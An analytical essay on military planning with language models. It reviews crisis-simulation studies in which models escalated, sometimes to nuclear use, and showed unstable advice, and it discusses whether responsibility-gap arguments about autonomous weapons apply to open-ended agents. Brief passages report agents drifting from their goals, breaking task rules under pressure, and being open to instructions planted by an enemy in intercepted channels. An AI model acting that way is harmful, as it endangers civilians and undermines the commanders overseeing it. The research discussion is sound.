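DASH tested whether plans would work. Several other studies have placed models in invented crises to examine whether they recommend force too readily, which DASH did not test.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one language model at a time play eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at first, and none showed a significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In a scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs the score rose by more than half in a single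 turn, and the researchers could not easily predict when. Nuclear attacks made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario and about 7 per cent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack in any scenario.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which Rivera and colleagues did not do. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated such teams, with 80 games for each set-up. For 16 of 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, however,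 the comparison could have missed fairly large differences. GPT-3.5 matched the humans on the most actions but was also more likely than the other two models to open fire on Chinese vessels, so a high number of matches does not make a model safe.

More capable models have not been more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing. Part of this aggression may be role-play, since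 the prompts gave the leaders personalities and described one as unpredictable.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on nuclear policy through multiple-choice questions, instead of having models play against each other, and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

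GPT-5.2 was among those eight models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), it advised launching in at least 93 per cent of runs. Touchent framed the decision as a move in a board game, told the model that its side expected to win, and ruled out retaliation. The same model can therefore look restrained or reckless depending on the set-up, so a model's escalation rate means little without a description of how the researchers asked the question.

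### Asking again and rewording the question

A planner who submits the same request twice may get different advice. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much answers varied in the Taiwan scenario. They let five models answer in their own words, collected the answers in sets of 20 and scored every pair from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. In trials on other texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The researchers took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning, and all five models exceeded it.

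The score may exaggerate how much the advice differs in practice. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now, while the second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. But both began with talks at the United Nations, and a president might reasonably read them as two versions of the same cautious policy.

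Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

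Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike but does not ensure consistency, because two officers will rarely phrase a request the same way. Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt using synonyms and different sentence structures. The answers still varied more than one would expect from texts with the same meaning.

Other changes in wording had larger effects. In Touchent's game, when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English, which changed nothing about the conflict, raised the English figure to 93 per cent. With 30 runs per condition, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The wording made little difference to five other models, which recommended launching in most runs in every language.

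Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This significantly increased nuclear recommendations in three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Changing the state that the model advised had a larger effect: the average rate of nuclear threats and strikes was about 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Payne found a still larger effect from deadlines. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

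In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) use this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They reran a simplified version of Rivera's game on a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times for each condition. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut it by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

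Their result shows that a careful user can get more cautious advice from at least one model. But if 50 well-chosen words can more than halve the score, careless wording might raise it. The score also measured only escalation, so a nation that gave up all its aims would do very well on it. Instructions can also backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalating the crisis. Protecting American personnel ranked higher on the list, which may explain this.

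### Whether the options really differ

Much less evidence exists on whether a model's plans are real alternatives. COA-GPT's standing instructions require each plan to differ significantly from the others, but Goecks and Waytowich did not measure whether the plans did. The prompt they published for generating plans asks for a single course of action, so the model had no other plan in the same answer to compare it with. They attribute the variation in scores to the diversity of the plans, but a small change to a plan can also alter its score a great deal, and two very different plans can score the same.

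The Air Force's figures give the number of options but not how much they differ. Three hundred plans for attacking a radar site might include a hundred that differ only in take-off time. If all 300 are air strikes, they do not help a commander who would rather jam the radar or fly around it. Producing many options also does not require a language model. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that systematically generates thousands of alternatives for a battalion and uses field manuals to estimate how each would turn out.

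Lamparth and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that one model may provide a narrow range of views. When their models simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to argue their way to an agreement. Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the actions chosen. Newer models may well do better, but a staff that asks one model to play both a hawk and a dove may not get two independent opinions.

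Asking a second model might help more. On escalation questions, Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models. Submitting a request several times is another easy check. A model may answer the same request differently each time, which makes a single answer unreliable but also means that an officer who repeats the request can see other answers the model could have given.

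Fixed menus can also hide options that a model would have proposed. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models selected it in 40 of 136 answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. On arms control, they selected it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

### From simulations to a headquarters

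Most of the crisis studies concern decisions a president would make, such as whether to threaten nuclear war, and provide little evidence about how often a model would misrank radar sites. The models in Rivera's and Payne's studies also acted without human review, whereas officers might reject a wild proposal. In these respects, the simulations may make planning tools look more dangerous than they are.

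A working system also has its own instructions, documents and software tools, which could make it perform better or worse than the model alone. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each system as its users have configured it, and they limit their findings to the model versions they tested. That is a serious limitation for a platform like Maven, which changed its language models during 2026. The instability of the advice is the finding most likely to apply to other systems, because it appears in both free-text and multiple-choice answers, and in models from both 2024 and 2026.

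In other respects, the tests are too easy. COA-GPT received a complete and correct list of enemy units, while a headquarters works from detections and reports that may be wrong or out of date. The tests also skipped mission analysis, because the researchers wrote the objective themselves. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), which describes a design that uses a language model to extract tasks from a commander's written order, warns that mistakes in this analysis make flawed plans much more likely.

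Some newer systems check their own drafts. *IFPV* (2026) combines a language-model planner with a demanding simulation that returns numerical feedback on each plan. Such a check could catch an aircraft that would run out of fuel or two units that need the same bridge at the same time, but not an outdated database entry that both the planner and the simulation relied on.

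## Why narrow autonomous weapons are said to leave no responsibility gap

Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap disagree with Sparrow and argue that someone is always responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Their main arguments date from before armed forces started using language models in their headquarters.

### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives the most careful version for commanders. He first defines a responsibility gap, which he thought nobody had yet done precisely. A gap exists if and only if:

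1. a merely minimal agent does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. a human who had done the same thing would be responsible for it.

Himmelreich assumes that autonomous weapons are merely minimal agents, which can form beliefs, decide and act in a limited sense but cannot be morally responsible. The first condition excludes floods and landslides, which also kill people without anyone being responsible. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, finds the third condition too vague. A pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers in thick fog might have an excuse, while one who saw their white flags would not. The definition does not specify which pilot to imagine.

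For the sake of argument, Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control. He denies that the commander has none. On his definition, which he calls robust tracking control, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

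This test is demanding, because an order that only makes an outcome more likely fails it. Himmelreich applies it to two cases. In Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular enemy compound at a set time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound in every similar situation in which she gave the order, and in none in which she did not. She therefore controls this outcome, however far away she is.

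In Command 2, she orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and has no contact with it during the mission. It finds a legitimate target and attacks. She does not control that attack, because in similar situations the same order would have led the weapon to another target or to none. Himmelreich distinguishes two outcomes of sending it out:

- Outcome A: the weapon bombs this particular target.
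- Outcome B: the weapon bombs some target or no target.

Himmelreich distinguishes a particular outcome from a probabilistic one. The commander controls the probabilistic outcome, since it occurs whenever she deploys the weapon and never otherwise. This outcome covers everything that could follow from deployment, so controlling it only amounts to controlling whether the weapon is deployed. It still matters morally, because some of the results it covers are terrible and have a certain chance of happening. Himmelreich argues that whoever controls the deployment controls whether other people face that chance.

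His next case, Random Killing, makes this more convincing. A killer has two victims and a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. He starts the machine and the first victim dies. He could not control which victim died, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. His control over whether one of them would die is enough to make him responsible.

Unlike the killer, the commander did not intend the deaths that resulted, which were those of surrendering soldiers bombed by the weapon. Himmelreich therefore adds Failed Rescue, in which a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander wanted the opposite result and may have made the right decision, but people can still ask her to explain why she took the risk. The case differs from war in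 that the climber stood to gain from the attempt, while the surrendering soldiers gained nothing from the patrol. If anything, this gives the military commander more to justify.

Himmelreich mostly sets the epistemic condition aside, but he thinks commanders will usually meet it. Everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people, and he expects armed forces to test autonomous weapons before use and tell commanders how likely the weapons are to malfunction.

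### Answering for a risk and answering for a death

Many people will feel that the commander is responsible for the soldiers' deaths, and that responsibility for a risk is too little. Himmelreich shows that this feeling belongs to a set of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control the particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

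Philosophers have rejected each of these three claims. The first does not hold under a weaker definition of control. People who believe in moral luck reject the second, because they think we can be responsible for outcomes beyond our control. Himmelreich rejects the third. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that disputes about gaps map onto older disputes in the theory of responsibility. The three claims support this view, because they would cause the same difficulty for an officer whose artillery shell drifted in the wind.

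Rejecting the third claim has a drawback. Suppose two commanders send identical weapons on identical patrols. One weapon harms nobody it should not, and the other kills the surrendering soldiers. Both commanders took the same risk, so on Himmelreich's account both are responsible for the same thing, and the dead men's families may feel that this ignores the deaths. His account also leaves a gap by his own definition. If the commander is responsible only for the risk, then a minimal agent carried out the bombing and no one is responsible for the bombing as such, though a human pilot might well have been.

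Himmelreich replies that our intuition is clear about whether someone is responsible but much less clear about what exactly she is responsible for. The killer may be responsible for the first victim's death because he controlled whether one of the two would die. Similarly, the commander may owe an explanation for these deaths, and perhaps an apology, because of the risk she took.

This seems right as an account of answerability. The second commander must answer to families and the first does not, although they made the same decision. But this does not show that either commander deserves blame, which Himmelreich says depends on further facts, such as the evidence the commander had and whether she took the kind of risk her role allows. His argument therefore closes the gap in answerability, but there may still be a gap in blame.

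### Tracing the harm back to the launch

Tracing theories try to connect the commander to the death itself. They hold that a person can be responsible for something she could not control if it results from an earlier action that was within her control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she chose to drive knowing that one was possible. The chapter argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in the same position. She cannot predict its particular decisions, but she knows the kinds of accident that can happen, such as the death of civilians. By taking that risk, she becomes a candidate for punishment if the harm occurs. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may remain where nobody could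 have foreseen the harm.

The example works partly because it is easy to imagine the driver as reckless. Suppose instead that her last seizure was ten years ago and her doctor and the licensing authority have cleared her to drive. She still knows there is a small risk, and she should still face the cyclist, but few people would want to punish her. Tracing shifts attention from the moment of harm to the earlier decision, and if that decision was careful, there is no fault to trace.

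In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) had already objected that it would be unfair to blame officers for decisions they did not control. He wrote that doing so could be "a grave injustice to our own military personnel".

The strength of this objection depends on what follows from being responsible. It is fair to ask an officer why she launched the weapon and what she knew about it, but it would be unfair to imprison her for bad luck. It also matters whether she had a choice. Himmelreich limits his argument to commanders who could have decided against deployment, so it gives no reason to hold responsible a lieutenant who launched the weapon on a superior's orders and had no real alternative.

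Another proposal is that a human should volunteer to take the blame for what a robot will do. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne (2025) mentions that he and Tonkens had earlier argued that a person can accept this blame in advance. An officer who freely agrees has much less reason to complain of unfairness. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy, just as a father does not become guilty by offering to serve his son's prison sentence.

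### Tolerated errors and blameless deaths

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault but argue that this need not make the weapons wrong. Their argument starts from engineering, where every system has what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have. To set it, one weighs the cost of making the system safer against how valuable the system is, how much harm its failures would do and who would suffer that harm.

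A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to five tons for 100 years, at temperatures between −20 and 50 °C. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry whose driver ignored the posted limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the inspector probably is too. But if the cause is rain so severe that it should be expected only once in 300 years, any deaths may be no one's fault, because the money needed to strengthen the bridge against such rain could do more good elsewhere.

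With medicines, a single case does not show whether something went wrong. Suppose a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. When one man hallucinates, researchers cannot tell whether the drug meets that standard without counting side effects across everyone who takes it. Simpson and Müller say that the drug company is responsible for the harm and may owe him compensation, but may have been justified in selling the drug.

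Simpson and Müller divide the duties for autonomous weapons similarly. Public authorities regulate design and manufacture, engineers build the weapon to the required standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who neglects these duties is to blame for the deaths that result. But if everyone fulfils them, and it is permissible to deploy a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, Simpson and Müller conclude that no one would be blameworthy for the non-combatants' deaths. They therefore reject Sparrow's claim that there is a gap in responsibility, but accept that there can be a gap in blame.

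The argument then depends on when such an error rate is permissible, and they give two conditions. First, a force with autonomous weapons must impose a lower risk of wrongful death on the other side's non-combatants than an all-human force would. Second, the risk from the force with autonomous weapons must be as low as technology allows. They compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers gain from it if they are less likely to drown than before.

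Sparrow could accept most of this and say it proves his point, because nobody deserves blame for some of the deaths. Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, but that standard creates a problem for their own argument. They discuss a population of 20 million in which everyone has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11 but makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy because it sacrifices some people's safety for the benefit of others.

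Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons avoid this objection as long as the risk to the other side's non-combatants falls. But the average risk can fall while some people's risk rises. A weapon that attacks radars might spare a town from inaccurate bombing but endanger the technicians at a civilian weather radar, whom no pilot would have attacked. For those technicians, the weapon is like the second policy. The first condition should therefore hold for each group at risk. Simpson and Müller do not claim to settle the factual question of whether a given weapon meets it. They consider the conditions easiest to meet in air-to-air combat, underwater and in nearly uninhabited areas, where there are few civilians.

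### Responsibility shared among many people

Several people may be responsible for the same death, whereas the arguments about commanders consider only one. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that if the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who designed, programmed and used it, according to what each knew or should have known and could have done differently. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard also holds that it makes no moral difference whether a decision procedure is run by software or by an office full of workers.

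The obvious reply is that some things fall between a tool and a full moral agent. Sparrow's example is the child soldier, who makes real decisions that his officers do not control but is too immature to be responsible for them. Simpson and Müller answer that the officers are responsible for the killings because they armed the child, just as someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible for the crash. This is a good answer, but it works because arming a child is already wrong. It does not show who is to blame when a commander deploys a well-tested weapon that she had good reason to use.

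Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, rejects the claim that a targeting decision is morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. According to Champagne, she also rejects the idea that robots could become autonomous. On that view, robots are tools, and people remain responsible for using them carelessly. Königs cites her in support of this. But the argument for a responsibility gap assumes only that the machines are unpredictable, so a reply like Burri's must also show that users can foresee roughly what might go wrong.

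Sharing responsibility helps most when several people have made mistakes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes the 1987 capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where a crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was also faulty, so blame could be divided. In the hard cases about weapons, the programmers, testers and commander have all taken proper care, so there is no blame to divide. Each can still be answerable for their own part, but a grieving family might hear an accurate account of every part and still not know whom to hold answerable for the decision.

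*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any accountability gap from AI to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". That explanation is plausible for an army that keeps no records or never decides who must check what. It does not explain the deaths Simpson and Müller describe, for which no one is to blame, because those occur even when institutions have chosen well.

### Whether a gap would matter

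Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist, and understands them as gaps in blame. A machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice, so he challenges those who believe in gaps to describe a hard case in which it does excuse someone. Simpson and Müller's permissible malfunctions are probably the best candidates, but bridges and medicines produce them too, so one might say that they involve no gap peculiar to autonomy.

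Königs asks why responsibility gaps would be bad. One worry is that people will be careless if nobody can blame them. Königs answers that careless people can still be blamed, punished and held liable for compensation, so they still have reasons to take care. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect. Königs replies that an army can distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available, whether or not anyone is responsible for the remaining errors. It can show respect in other ways, for instance with a monument or a minute's silence, and above all by killing fewer civilians.

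Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition. He points out that if Matthias had called it "the responsibility problem", nobody could have said that it existed but was not a problem. But Königs defines a gap by two facts, that no one is to blame and that the machine's autonomy is the reason, and it is fair to ask whether we should regret those facts. Champagne's stronger objection is that we usually find out a manufacturer was careless because its machine malfunctioned, and with an autonomous machine it may be impossible to link the harm to anything the manufacturer did.

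The malaria drug example suggests how this could weaken the incentives that Königs relies on. If one wrongful strike is not enough to show whether a weapon meets its standard, an investigator may be unable to tell a careless developer from an unlucky one. Both will say that some errors were to be expected. Deterrence then requires someone independent to examine the records of many strikes.

Königs's answer about respect also leaves out Sparrow's claim that the relatives of the dead are entitled to learn why the deaths happened, including who is responsible and what their reasons were. Relatives can learn this from an answerable commander but not from a monument. If Himmelreich is right, they can learn it even when nobody deserves blame, which makes a gap in blame alone much easier to accept.

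### A weapon that hunts radars

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) describes Israel's Harpy drone as searching for enemy radars "in a circumscribed area". A hypothetical weapon attacks one class of air-defence radar inside a 20-by-20-kilometre box for two hours, and can make at most four attacks. Each attack has a 1 per cent chance of striking something it should not, such as a weather radar.

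If the weapon makes all four attacks, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. The errors may be related, because a weapon that misidentifies a weather radar once will probably do so again. Even so, if the chance of error in each attack is still 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike cannot exceed 4 per cent.

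These limits on targets, area, time and effects make up the weapon's operating envelope, within which engineers have tested it and the armed forces have authorised its use. The officer who launches it knows where and when mistakes could happen, what they would probably look like and how many there could be, even though she does not know which radars it will attack or whether it will make a mistake. She also needs to know the size of the warhead, because the 1 per cent refers to wrongful strikes rather than deaths, and a wrongful strike may kill nobody or a whole maintenance crew.

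She can also reduce the risk. Limiting the weapon to two attacks lowers the chance of a wrongful strike to about 2 per cent. If there is an airport at the edge of the area, she can move the box or wait until the weather radar is off. She can call off the mission and send crewed aircraft instead. If crews hit the wrong object in 2 per cent of such attacks, with similar effects, the weapon is safer on average and may satisfy Simpson and Müller's first condition. If crews do so in only 0.5 per cent, the weapon fails that condition.

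Suppose she launches it and it kills two technicians at a weather radar. She did not control that particular strike, but she did control whether people in the box would face a 3.9 per cent risk of something like it. She can tell the technicians' families why the air-defence radars mattered, what the tests had shown and why she thought the risk acceptable. If she never checked whether there were civilian radars in the box, she is to blame. If she checked properly and intelligence had no record of this one, she may not be, and the families will also have questions for the people who compiled the records.

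The authorities who approved the weapon accepted the combined risk of all its launches. If forces launch it 100 times and it makes four attacks each time, they should expect about four wrongful strikes, and the chance of at least one is about 98 per cent. An officer can reasonably hope that her own mission will go well, but whoever approves the whole programme knows that innocent people will almost certainly come under attack and has to justify that in advance.

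Sparrow himself might not find a gap here. If a weapon's autonomy means only that nobody can always predict what it will do, he writes, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander remains responsible for the decision to fire. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like this. One weapon he described, LOCAAS, was an American munition under development that was to search 33 square miles, about a fifth of the area in the example. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, he provisionally concluded that the objections he had considered so far did not rule out autonomous weapons "in certain constrained roles against particular sorts of targets", then looked for a deeper objection based on respect.

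The example depends on a bounded-envelope premise, the assumption that a deployer can state in advance the range of things a system may do and how often it errs. Even for a radar-hunting weapon, the error rate is hard to state. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that not even a rifle has a single reliability figure, because it jams more often in a swamp or a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. The officer needs an error rate measured in conditions like those she is sending the weapon into, because a rate of 1 per cent on an empty test range is a poor guide to how often the weapon will err in a box with an airport in it.

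The envelope can also fail. Suppose a fault sends the weapon 60 kilometres outside the box, where it hits a hospital. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count as part of the outcome a commander controls. If testers had warned the officer of a one in 10,000 chance that the weapon would leave the box, hitting the hospital was part of the risk she took. If nobody could have known of the fault, she can still explain why she launched the weapon, but she cannot say she weighed this danger and found it acceptable.

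## Whether those arguments hold for open-ended agents

The officer who launches the radar weapon can say in advance what it may do and how often it errs. The bounded-envelope premise is that every deployer can do this. None of the philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap lists it as a premise. It is a reconstruction of what their arguments depend on, and some of them depend on it more than others.

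Suppose a supply convoy will set out tomorrow, and a staff officer instructs a language-model agent to "find and rank threats to the convoy". The agent can search drone video, object-recognition results, intercepted messages and old patrol reports, and can request more surveillance. It returns a ranked list with a paragraph on each threat. The commander approves strikes on the top three. The second turns out to be a van carrying farm workers, which the agent had described as an enemy vehicle scouting the route.

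### Which arguments need the premise

A commander can pass Himmelreich's control test however general the agent is. Applied to the agent, his probabilistic outcome is that the staff use the agent and some harm or none follows. This occurs whenever the commander orders the staff to use the agent and never otherwise, so she controls it. She passes only because the outcome includes the use of the agent, since a strike can kill the wrong people without one. By the same reasoning, she would pass if she asked a fortune-teller to rank the threats.

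The convoy commander is still answerable for using the agent, but she can say much less about the risk she accepted. The radar officer can tell a bereaved family that she accepted a 3.9 per cent chance of a wrongful strike, and why. The convoy commander can say only that she accepted some unknown chance that something would go wrong. Himmelreich thinks commanders can foresee that mistakes might happen, an insight "trivial enough for anyone to foresee", and this is as true of the agent as of the weapon. But he also finds it plausible that the standard of foresight rises with the stakes, and a commander deciding whom to kill should foresee more than the possibility of a mistake.

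Simpson and Müller's argument depends on the premise from the start. They write that a tolerance level usually comes from a specification of the conditions in which a system should work, such as the bridge's temperatures and loads. If nobody can write that specification, nobody can tell whether the strike on the van was a malfunction that the tolerance level allowed for. Their first condition, that the machines must lower the risk to the other side's non-combatants, is also hard to check when nobody knows how much risk the agent imposes.

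Their argument also relies on licensing. Regulators license a drug as a type, so what they learn from one batch holds for the next. An agent that acquires new documents and memories, and sometimes a new underlying model, is hard to license this way.

Simpson and Müller conjecture that blameless malfunctions of this kind occur only in machines that cannot revise the ends their programmers set. They compare more autonomous machines to child soldiers, and hold whoever armed the machine responsible. The convoy agent fits neither case neatly, because the officer sets its end but it works out intermediate goals for itself, such as finding out who owns the van.

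Tracing arguments connect the commander to the death through her earlier decision. They need the first half of the premise, that she knew what sort of harm the agent could cause. The driver with epilepsy knew what sort of accident a seizure could cause. Whether the convoy commander had the same kind of knowledge depends on how finely one describes the harm. She knew that the wrong people could die, but she may never have imagined that the agent would request the drone watching another road, and that a patrol there would drive into an ambush. If "people could die" is specific enough, tracing works for almost any system used in war. If it isn't, tracing fails when an agent does something new. Judging how reckless she was also requires the second half of the premise, the error rate.

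### Five dimensions of an envelope

The radar weapon's task is to hit one class of transmitter. The word "threat" has no comparable definition, and could cover a missile launcher, a weak bridge, a crowd at a junction or a man with a phone. Part of the appeal of agents is that they can be given such vague goals. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic 2026) explains that programmers of earlier systems had to anticipate each goal, such as raising an alert when something crosses a perimeter. A commander can tell an agent in ordinary words that a hostage may be in one of several trucks, and the agent can search all the footage for a colour that matches the hostage's clothes.

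Vague tasks are hard to test. Testers can't try every case even with simple software, so they sort cases into classes that should produce the same behaviour and try a few from each. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this fails. An agent proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other is shielding the main attacking force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before the attack. A tester who classes both moves as "unit reassignment" and samples only the first will miss the dangerous one.

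The radar weapon's inputs are radio signals, which engineers can reproduce on a test range. The agent chooses what to read next based on what it has already read, so two runs that start with the same documents may use different evidence. If it concludes early on that the danger comes from the north, it may never open the reports from the south. Language models can also mistake text they retrieve for instructions, and an enemy could exploit this by planting a message in a channel it knows the other side intercepts.

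The weapon's tools are a seeker and a warhead, and these stay the same. An agent may have a database search, a route planner and the ability to delegate parts of the job to other agents, and staff can add more tools after testing ends. Testing the parts separately does not show how the whole system will behave. Richard and colleagues imagine one agent planning supplies, another planning strikes and a third planning surveillance. Each produces a sound plan, but the plans assume different timetables, and the fault appears only when someone combines them. Human staffs often catch such conflicts by talking to each other.

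The weapon also has few possible outputs, because it either attacks or doesn't, and it can attack at most four times. The agent's output is text, which can be wrong in one detail or throughout, and can omit the only threat that matters. A single bad inference, such as that white vans belong to the enemy, can make twenty entries wrong.

The last dimension is duration. The weapon works for two hours, while an agent with a lasting memory may run for months and carry its conclusions from one convoy to the next. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent keeps a picture of the situation at sea while the officers on watch change. It passes on its own inferences along with what the sensors observed, without marking which is which. The system now behaves differently from the one the testers examined, but the software's version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

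### Why the radar calculation does not carry over

The radar weapon's 3.9 per cent was calculated from four attacks, each with a known chance of error. The same calculation can be tried on an agent's steps. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to rank the threats, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance of a bad ranking is different, because many errors will be harmless, such as a misspelt village, and the agent may correct others later. The errors are also not independent, because each step starts from the results of earlier ones. Even with related errors, the weapon's total could not exceed 4 per cent, but the same upper limit for the agent is 200 × 0.5 per cent, or 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. The number of steps is also unknown before the run, and could be 50 or 500.

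A better method is to ignore the steps and count bad rankings. Testers could test the agent on 1,000 past convoys whose real dangers are now known. If it made no serious mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of serious mistakes on such convoys is below about 0.3 per cent. The commander would then have a useful result to cite. But someone would first have to decide what the right ranking was in each case, which is harder than checking whether a missile hit a radar.

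The figure would hold for an agent with the same model, tools and instructions, working on convoys like the 1,000. It would not hold if the officer typed "find and rank threats to the field hospital", even though this might feel like the same request to her. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues for asking whether a system is reliable for a given task and user, rather than in general. That is good advice for a weapon with one task, but an open-ended agent's task and user can both change each time somebody types a sentence.

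### What current tests predict

Richard and colleagues examined 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices for testing military systems. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, including that testers can specify a system's inputs, that repeated trials are comparable and that the system's objective stays fixed. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. The researchers conclude that a force can complete every required test without gaining good grounds for predicting how an agent will behave in use.

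The argument is careful, but most of it is inferred from how agents and tests work, and the researchers ran no experiments of their own. They also saw only public documents, and secret programmes may do better.

Most of the experiments cited on this question found language models and agents unreliable in some way. Language models can give different answers on repeated runs, even at settings that users expect to remove all variation. Agents often fail at long tasks because small mistakes accumulate. Some drift from the goals they were given, and many leading models broke the rules of the task when testers put them under pressure to achieve a result. When tests changed the goal halfway through, even agents with high overall success rates could recover poorly. Few of these experiments involved military work, so they are better evidence that such failures exist than of how often they would affect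 a headquarters.

The nuclear studies are a clearer example of a test result that did not generalize to another task. GPT-5.2 looked restrained in Jensen and colleagues' questions but reckless in Touchent's board game. Touchent designed the game to make a launch attractive, so the difference in its behavior is probably larger than it would be between two ordinary staff tasks.

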